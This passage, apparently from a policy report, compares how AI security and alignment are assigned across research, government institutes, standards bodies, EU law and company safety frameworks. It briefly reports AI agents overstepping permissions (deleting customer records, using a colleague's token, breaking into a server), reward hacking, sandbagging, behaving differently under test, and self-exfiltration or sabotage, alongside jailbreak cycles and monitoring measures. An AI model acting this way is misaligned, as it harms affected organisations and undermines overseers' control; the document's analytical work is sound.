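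Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) goes further and extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, to argue that AI security and alignment have built-in limits. Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, and security as the ability to withstand attacks that push a system out of alignment. Under these definitions, alignment is a setting that security engineers protect. The paper hardly addresses Yudkowsky's main worry, an AI that pursues the wrong goal when nobody is attacking it.

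Some security specialists also consider misbehavior that involves no attacker. In the summary of his guide for officials, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), Eric Rescorla says that AI systems can misbehave badly even without an attacker, then discusses what attackers can do.

Many security professionals have probably ignored alignment rather than rejected it. The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, previously worked for the country's signals intelligence agency and has spent years trying to interest security colleagues in AI safety. Many were tired of AI after a decade of overpromising salespeople, and associated it with science fiction. Their employers paid them to prevent ransomware, data leaks and regulatory breaches. Even those who became interested often couldn't find a job applying their skills to the problem.

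The founder could sell training only by advertising compliance and career prospects. The course included the paperclip thought experiment and let participants build and manipulate a model, and many finished it alarmed about AI safety. People who pay for such a course aren't typical, and the founder has an interest in its success. But the account fits Abbott's view that organisations control much professional work. If an employer doesn't make misalignment part of anyone's job, few of its security staff will have a reason to study it.

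### What alignment researchers say about security

Alignment researchers dismiss security just as sweepingly, arguing that it treats the symptoms and would not hold against a more capable system. Schneier once distinguished between cryptography that stops a little sister from reading someone's files and cryptography that stops a major government. Arbital adds a third kind of security, which stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and calls it "unobtainable". Strengthening one barrier would be like building a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, since an intruder can walk around it. An AI that can talk to people could also manipulate them. The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm, with containment only as a backup.

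This argument is about systems far more capable than people. It doesn't show that permissions are useless against current agents, which often stay within them. It also raises a problem for alignment researchers, because if people can't tell whether they have contained a superintelligence, they may not be able to tell whether they have aligned one either.

Each side points to what the other can't verify and concludes that its own defence should come first. A developer can use both defences, and neither has to be perfect if they tend to fail for different reasons. Some researchers already design oversight on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy.

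### Attack, patch and attack again

Williams-King and colleagues, including machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, apply the history of computer security to safety fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model to refuse harmful requests. They describe a cycle in which somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer trains the model to resist it, and somebody finds another. Attackers have the advantage because a new jailbreak may need only a few sentences, while a new defence takes research and retraining. One simple phrase worked as a jailbreak on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

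They draw six comparisons:

| Problem with language models | Precedent in computer security | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model in one stream | Programs that confuse data with commands in memory; memory errors make up about 70% of reported flaws | Change the design, because patching won't end the contest |
| New jailbreaks are cheap to find | Attacks that use a flaw nobody knew about | Invest early in defences that make attacks more expensive |
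| Safety training comes after most of a model's learning | Internet routing, whose designers did not plan for security | Build protection in from the start |
| A model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted | Network operators who announce false routes to divert traffic | Check the result independently |
| A model may behave differently during tests | Malicious software that detects a test machine | Don't take good behaviour in a test as proof |
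| A failure could be catastrophic | NASA's flight software | Use mathematical methods that can give guarantees |

The comparison with memory errors is the most helpful. Decades of patching programs in older languages such as C did not solve the problem, but newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design. The routing comparison is weaker because network operators are separate organisations with their own interests, while a single model with a badly chosen score has no rival owner.

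Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. Developers have done somewhat better than this suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* found that improved training made prompt injection succeed less often, but an attacker who can try many times may still succeed.

The more principled approaches they recommend would build safety into a system's design. In one, a model would have to prove that an action is harmless, and a simple program would check the proof before the model could act. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, and a valid proof is valid however intelligent its author is. Another approach, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, keeps an AI uncertain about what people want, so that it prefers to ask before doing something they might regret. Bengio himself proposes estimating an upper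 limit on the probability that an action will cause harm, and acting cautiously in light of it.

Through careful engineering that cost about $30 million a year, NASA reduced the errors in a 400,000-line program to about four, or one in every 100,000 lines. Ordinary professional software of that size would contain between 6,000 and 20,000 errors. NASA could state what its software had to do, but Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to write human intentions precisely enough for a proof.

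*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same field. It treats the arms race as permanent and recommends several overlapping defences, continual updates, monitoring for unusual behaviour and constant checks on every user and component. Yudkowsky warns in his dialogue against relying on a series of weak fences, because an attacker who gets past one may get past them all in the same way. This objection is serious if the defences share a weakness, as two filters built on the same model might. It is weaker when they work differently, as do safety training and a limit on an agent's permissions, which developers can already combine.

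## How have governments and standards bodies divided the work?

Researchers can leave open whether alignment is a kind of security, but governments and standards committees have to assign each problem to someone, and their choices affect who gets money and authority. These choices show in the names of institutes and the definitions that committees adopt.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

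Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications" and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. These all involve a person misusing AI, so they suit the way security engineers work.

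The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle also said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. At the launch in 2023, however, the government had promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control, so eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure.

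Some of the early recruiting supports Hogarth. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for someone to build a team on loss of control, starting with models that can copy or improve themselves. It also sought a leader for a team that would combine machine learning and security to test how well models' protections withstand threats.

In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account than he had given in Munich. He repeated the list of crimes and weapons, but added that risks might also come "from the models themselves", which the announcement had not mentioned. He also explained that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. Kyle may have changed his account to suit his audience, as Tyndall did when describing science, though a parliamentary committee would also expect more detail than a press release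 contains.

### Did the British institute's work change?

The AI Security Institute kept working on alignment after its change of name and gave it more prominence. The trade association techUK (2025) summarised the institute's new research agenda that May and listed alignment and control as one of the agenda's three priorities. In a recruitment notice, the institute divided its technical work by the source of the danger, with a safeguards team to counter misuse by people and control and alignment teams to counter loss of control.

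The institute also runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the programme two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is to design systems that don't attempt them. These roughly match the defences that security specialists and alignment researchers, respectively, want to put first. The institute funds both and describes the danger in each case as a threat to "our collective security". By February 2026 the programme had chosen 60 projects and had £27 million in total funding, according to the AI Security Institute (2026).

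For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute tested whether models could complete simplified versions of self-replication and AI research tasks. The report has separate chapters on safeguards, loss of control and effects on society. The institute also still uses the older term "safety" in places. Its job advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* describes the mission as understanding "the safety of advanced AI systems" and counts loss of control among risks with security implications.

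So the renaming removed bias from the remit and added crime, but the work on alignment continued under the heading of security. This comparison covers only published work, and the AI Security Institute says in its agenda that some of its methods and objectives are too sensitive to publish, so the share of conventional security work may be larger than it looks.

By late 2026 ministers were also considering bringing loss of control into cybersecurity law. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. The changes were meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from new AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working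 out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

This settlement puts a problem that alignment researchers identified under a legal regime that security specialists built. That is practical because cybersecurity law already has routines for reporting incidents, and the government wanted to find a way to collect near misses too. But rules for hospitals and utilities apply to the organisations that an agent might harm, even though the cause may lie in how a developer trained the agent.

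The institute's directors also treated loss of control as an important issue. In late November they wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) introduced the letter to Danish newspaper readers with a warning that the people behind AI risked losing control of it.

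### America drops both words

In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes his complaint that officials had used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security". Most of the centre's six tasks nevertheless concerned security:

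- writing guidelines for securing AI systems and helping industry to develop voluntary standards
- making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- comparing the abilities of American and rival countries' systems
- looking for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems
- coordinating tests with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, among others
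- opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome, and promoting American dominance of AI standards

The list omits alignment and loss of control. The word "demonstrable" makes them harder to add, because the alignment community formed around dangers that nobody can yet fully demonstrate. The nearest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", applies to rivals' systems, and nobody is explicitly assigned to check whether an American model has learned to hide something from its developer.

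Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission had stayed the same under a new name. MacKenzie is right that the centre kept testing models, but Carvao's reading fits its list of tasks better.

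The centre's staff have still studied at least one alignment problem. Their research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which alignment researchers would call reward hacking. Security specialists might want to study it too, since a test doesn't measure hacking ability if the model finds the answers instead of breaking in.

A chemistry test shows how the demonstrable risks overlap with alignment. The company Scale AI developed it with the centre, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Officials wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, which is a security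 question. The models' failure to act on their own assessment of the danger would also interest an alignment researcher.

The second American renaming changed only the wording. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October CAISI, which is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had become CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". An agency could now apply alignment researchers' most alarming term to any AI system without taking on the problem they associate with it.

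Changes in who runs the centre have probably mattered more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In June Trump had also signed an executive order on advanced AI, which Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described as focused on cybersecurity. The order asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

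*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Without publications, outsiders can no longer compare the centre's work with its stated tasks.

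Journalists use different labels for the office. That story's headline calls it a centre for AI safety, while Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) calls it a security centre. The measure, which a House committee approved in June, was a bill to give the office a basis in law.

### The international network

The institutes' international association also changed its name. Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its 2024 mission statement described the members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement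 and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

The word "measurement" in the new name suits members that no longer agree on their purpose. In 2026 Singapore's institute was still publishing as a "safety" institute, while Britain's had switched to "security" and America's used neither word, but all three test models. The new name works as a boundary object because a laboratory can help improve a test without agreeing with the others about which results should cause alarm.

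### Was the change a good idea?

The simplest argument for "security" is that it describes the institute's work more accurately than "safety". Kyle told Parliament that the new name matched what the public would expect of such an organisation. Many people think "safety" includes discrimination in hiring, which the institute will not examine, so dropping the word is arguably more honest.

Security also has established allies in government. The British institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and alignment research has benefited from that association. In America, some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of what Britain spends.

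One objection is that a security institute has little reason to look for harms that involve no attacker, such as bias in a hiring tool. But Kyle named other programmes that would deal with bias, so Britain reassigned the subject instead of dropping it. Whether that was enough depends on whether those programmes can examine the most advanced models, as the institute does.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the closer ties with defence. It warned that the models that companies were offering to armed forces had security weaknesses. An institute that works closely with the military might find it awkward to tell its partners not to use these models, although it would be well placed to do so.

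The strongest objection is that neither country guarantees a place for alignment. British ministers chose to keep it, but their successors could drop it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on companies' goodwill even for access to models, because it has no legal power to demand it. The paper also credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. American officials could complete all six of their tasks without doing any work on alignment.

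### How standards define the words

Standards change more slowly than the names of institutes, and companies often have to meet them to sell a product. The two main international publishers of standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their Guide 51 sets out how committees in every industry should write about safety. Its 2014 edition defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

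Guide 51 does not distinguish between deliberate and accidental harm. It tells committees to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a driver may trust automatic braking too much. A committee could plausibly treat a common jailbreak as foreseeable misuse, since any developer can predict that users will try one.

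The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the standard on security vocabulary, defines information security as the "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". This definition doesn't mention an attacker either, and information becomes unavailable whether a clerk deletes a file by mistake or a thief wipes a disk.

The two standards therefore divide the field by what people could lose, while Lin and colleagues divide it by intent. The standards' approach makes the PocketOS incident easier to classify. The agent made a company's customer records unavailable, so it caused an information security failure whatever its motive. It was a safety failure under Guide 51 only if a database counts as property. The Claude model that borrowed a colleague's access token caused no harm to health, property or the environment, but it used confidential information without permission.

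NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, uses a third scheme. It lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Resilience means coping with unexpected events, whether or not an adversary caused them, so "secure and resilient" also covers some accidents.

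Alignment isn't one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The closest advice is under "safe", where NIST recommends that people be able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function. This advice doesn't address why the system departed from it. NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks. One is "information security", which includes both attacks on AI systems and the use of AI to attack others. Alignment isn't listed as a separate risk there either, though "human-AI configuration" covers people who trust a system too much or become attached to it.

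The framework has political critics too. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. That dispute was about what counts as an AI risk and involved neither alignment nor security. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework under its original title, along with plans for a critical infrastructure version.

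### Which committee writes what

ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. SC 27 has written security standards, including the 27000 series, since long before language models. SC 42, founded in 2017, writes standards on AI. Its guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), lists safety and security as separate objectives, along with others such as fairness and privacy, but doesn't list alignment. SC 27, rather than SC 42, has been drafting ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems.

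SC 42's closest work to alignment is ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), on controllability. It covers how a person or another system can take over from an automated system and hand control back. An alignment researcher would recognise the aim of keeping people in charge, but might ask what happens if the system acts to keep control. Such a standard assumes that engineers can build the controls and test whether they work.

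Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, as when an automatic brake stops a car. The IEC subcommittee SC 65A is responsible for the general standard on it. SC 42 and SC 65A formed a joint working group that produced ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. The report gives engineers two questions to ask about any AI component.

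The first is how the component affects safety. At usage level A, it is part of a safety function. At level B, engineers use it only to develop one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly. At level D, its designers have separated it well enough that it has no effect on the safety function.

The second question is how well engineers can check the technology. They can assess class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II doesn't satisfy those standards, but extra methods can compensate. Nobody has found good enough methods for class III.

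A network that recognises pedestrians and applies the brakes is at level A, and with enough extra testing it may belong in class II. A chat assistant on the same car's dashboard is at level D if it can't affect the brakes. If the carmaker lets the assistant drive, it moves to level A and most likely to class III. The scheme doesn't require anyone to determine the assistant's goals. It allows a poorly understood model in the car as long as the designers isolate it from anything dangerous, a precaution a security engineer would probably recommend too.

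TR 5469 is also the document in this group that draws most directly on alignment research. It discusses reward hacking and safe exploration, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as problems for systems that learn from their surroundings. It covers malicious inputs separately. The safety engineers treated part of the alignment programme as ordinary engineering, without adopting its fears about superintelligence. A technical report contains no requirements, so the working group went on to draft a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include them.

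The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of two further groups in Europe, has a committee on securing AI. The committee covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI as a tool for defenders. Its main standard is based on a British government code. ETSI published the standard as a technical specification in April 2025 and later made it a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal.

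Alignment isn't one of the 13, but some of the advice would help against a misaligned agent. For instance, developers should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

The other European group is JTC 21, which belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked those two organisations for standards in ten areas to support the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The Commission didn't address its request to ETSI, so following ETSI's standard doesn't by itself give a company that presumption, despite ETSI's expertise in AI security.

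The European Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act covers ten areas. Robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight are three separate areas, and alignment is not on the list. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee writing the standards, missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

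### What European law requires

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that control critical infrastructure. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system behaves, for instance by poisoning its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

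Article 15 thus follows the usual distinction between accidents and attacks. The agent that broke into a supplier's server for a price list fits neither category well, and the Act's separate rules on risk management and human oversight would be more relevant to it. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months for most uses, so it is worth checking which date now applies to a given system.

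The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It classes the most capable of these as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them.

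None of the duties in Article 55 mentions alignment. The word appears in recital 110, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which is not binding. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international discussions had identified. The alignment community's concern is therefore in the law only as background to a general duty.

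The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers safety and security together in one chapter. Independent experts drafted the code with the Commission's support, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the "Safety and Security" chapter.

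That chapter requires developers to assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computers
- harmful manipulation of people

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause. The list therefore includes both the main concern of alignment researchers and a concern of security specialists, and the same developer has to assess both by the same process. An agent that hacks on its own initiative could belong under both headings, but the overlap matters less when one team is responsible for the whole list.

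The chapter separates the two fields again in its remedies. Safety mitigations change or restrict what a model does, for example by training it to refuse. Security mitigations prevent people from stealing the model or tampering with it. But the code's advice on insider threats, a category taken from security departments, also covers a misaligned model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages its work.

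Jailbreaks show that the boundary is still uncertain. The code requires safety mitigations to withstand them, which makes them a safety matter. Recital 115 of the Act lists the circumvention of safety measures among the things cybersecurity protection should consider. A company that follows both texts has to deal with jailbreaks, but could reasonably give the job to either its safety or its security department.

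The table compares these documents with the official remits of the British and American institutes. "Adversary" means a person or organisation expected to cause trouble deliberately.

| Document | Body | Harm covered | Adversary assumed | Place of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's letter, 2025 | British government | Serious risks with security implications | Usually, but also risks from models themselves | Implied; the institute funds it by name |
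| Statement on CAISI, 2025 | US Department of Commerce | Risks to national security | Yes, mainly rival states and people who misuse AI | Absent |
| Guide 51, 2014 | ISO and IEC | Damage to health, property or the environment | No, but foreseeable misuse counts | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 27000, 2018 | SC 27 | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Not required | Absent |
| AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | NIST | Harm to people, organisations and the environment | For "secure", yes; for "safe", no | Not a separate characteristic; nearest is the ability to shut a system down |
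| ISO/IEC 23894, 2023 | SC 42 | Any effect on an organisation's objectives | Only for some risks | Not a listed objective |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024 | SC 42 with SC 65A | Failure of a safety function | Mostly no | Partly present, as reward hacking and safe exploration |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Compromise of AI systems and their data | Yes | Absent; limits on permissions help indirectly |
| AI Act, Article 15, 2024 | EU, with standards from JTC 21 | Errors, faults and attacks in high-risk systems | For cybersecurity, yes; for robustness, no | Absent |
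| AI Act, Article 55, 2024 | EU | Systemic risks from the most capable models | For some duties | In recital 110 only |
| Code of Practice, "Safety and Security" chapter, 2025 | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Four named systemic risks, and others the developer identifies | Yes, and the model itself may be an insider threat | Named as a possible cause of loss of control |

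## How do company frameworks assign safety, security and alignment?

Under the EU's code, developers have to assess four systemic risks, but each company decides which staff deal with them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already begun to decide this in their frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the other two followed within about eight months.

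The frameworks have much the same structure. A developer picks an ability that could lead to catastrophe, sets a threshold for it, tests its models and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. Security measures keep people from stealing or altering the model's weights. Deployment safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help. Alignment measures deal with a model that might do harm on its own initiative.

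The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main abilities of concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by a model; automated research | Help with biological or chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; AI research |
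| Security measures | Existing controls, plus research on stronger ones | Controls that meet a "High" standard | Levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND |
| Deployment safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, vetted access, searches for jailbreaks | Training to refuse, monitoring, vetted access | Training to refuse, monitoring, a safety case before release |
| Alignment measures | Limits on access, monitoring, tests of the model's abilities and inclinations | Training, oversight, limits on what the model can do | Automated monitoring, a safety case for some internal uses |
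| Trigger for alignment measures | A model with wide access that could plausibly commit sabotage | "High" hacking ability, when the company uses the model widely itself | Ability to undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |

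### Two dangerous abilities

If tests showed that a model could help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon, all three developers would protect both the product and the weights, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned its deployment and security protections as separate lists, and it still keeps both lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The deployment list has four layers: vetting users, filtering requests and answers as they arrive, checking conversations more slowly afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. The security list includes hardware keys, sweeps for listening devices, and fake model weights to lure intruders. This separation is close to Abbott's division of labour.

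A model that can do AI research is harder to classify. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that serves every researcher as a capable engineering assistant reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which requires only security controls. OpenAI thus treats theft as the main risk. Anthropic took nearly the opposite view in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop. One of its reasons was that the danger from such a model generally didn't depend on theft and came from "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", which looks like an alignment problem.

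By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending a good deal of security work against the model itself. Anthropic lists four kinds of evidence and protection against sabotage:

- dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can reach and reviewing their code
- tests showing that the models lack the ability to do irreversible damage
- monitoring or restricting how the company's own models behave
- evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

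Alignment researchers are the obvious source of evidence about a model's inclinations. Security engineers would recognise access limits, code review and monitoring as the measures they usually use against an untrustworthy employee. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

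OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework gave alignment more space. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, since the old version had only one sentence on alignment. But the post calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and notes that only the hacking category triggers them. That trigger makes some sense, because a model may need hacking skills to escape a company's controls, but it could miss a model that quietly sabotages code it has permission to edit.

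OpenAI also put several of the alignment community's main worries into "research categories", which it studies but does not tie to required safeguards. These worries include models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that copy themselves.

Google DeepMind asks when a model's reasoning and stealth would let it undermine human control. It proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a first defence. It says further measures still need research for models whose reasoning people can no longer follow. In September 2025 it added safety cases for large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

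Companies also changed which risks their frameworks cover in 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that one risk it dropped was mass manipulation, which OpenAI would handle through its rules for users instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation under the EU's code. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

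None of the three companies gives its security or alignment staff the final decision on release. At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their decision rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, it also needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees their decisions. In Abbott's terms, the specialists' jurisdiction over release is mostly advisory.

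### A scale from security engineers

In May 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND. They described 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribing staff or exploiting flaws in software, and defined five security levels. Each level is named after the strongest attacker that its defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
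| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same service on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

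Google DeepMind built RAND's security levels into its framework. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic says models that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research will likely need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". OpenAI describes controls such as access management and supplier checks without using RAND's levels.

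Security engineers could supply a scale because they already ranked attackers by skill and money. A company and a regulator can discuss an attacker's budget without agreeing on a theory of AI. Deployment safeguards have a rougher measure, since developers can count the jailbreaks people find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to report them. Alignment researchers have no comparable scale, partly because they can't specify the strength of a model's tendency to misbehave the way RAND specifies an attacker's budget.

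However, the scale ranks only people trying to steal weights, and a model working inside the company is already past most of the defences. Measures against corrupt employees would help somewhat, but RAND did not design the levels to contain a misaligned model.

Citing a security level also doesn't mean a company has reached it. Anthropic mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. Its own commitment is to pursue "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, and it had started those projects by April 2026.

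### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral commitment.

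Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

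Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

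The other two developers had given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to disclose the change publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind has said its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

Anthropic also changed the form of its requirements. Earlier versions of its policy listed controls for each "AI Safety Level", but the company found fixed lists too rigid, and for future models it now asks for a convincing argument instead. This moves the policy closer to the safety engineers' idea of a safety case, but it may also have weakened the specialists' position. Security staff could point to a missing item on a list of required controls as a reason to stop, whereas in an overall argument executives can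 weigh a weak control against other evidence.

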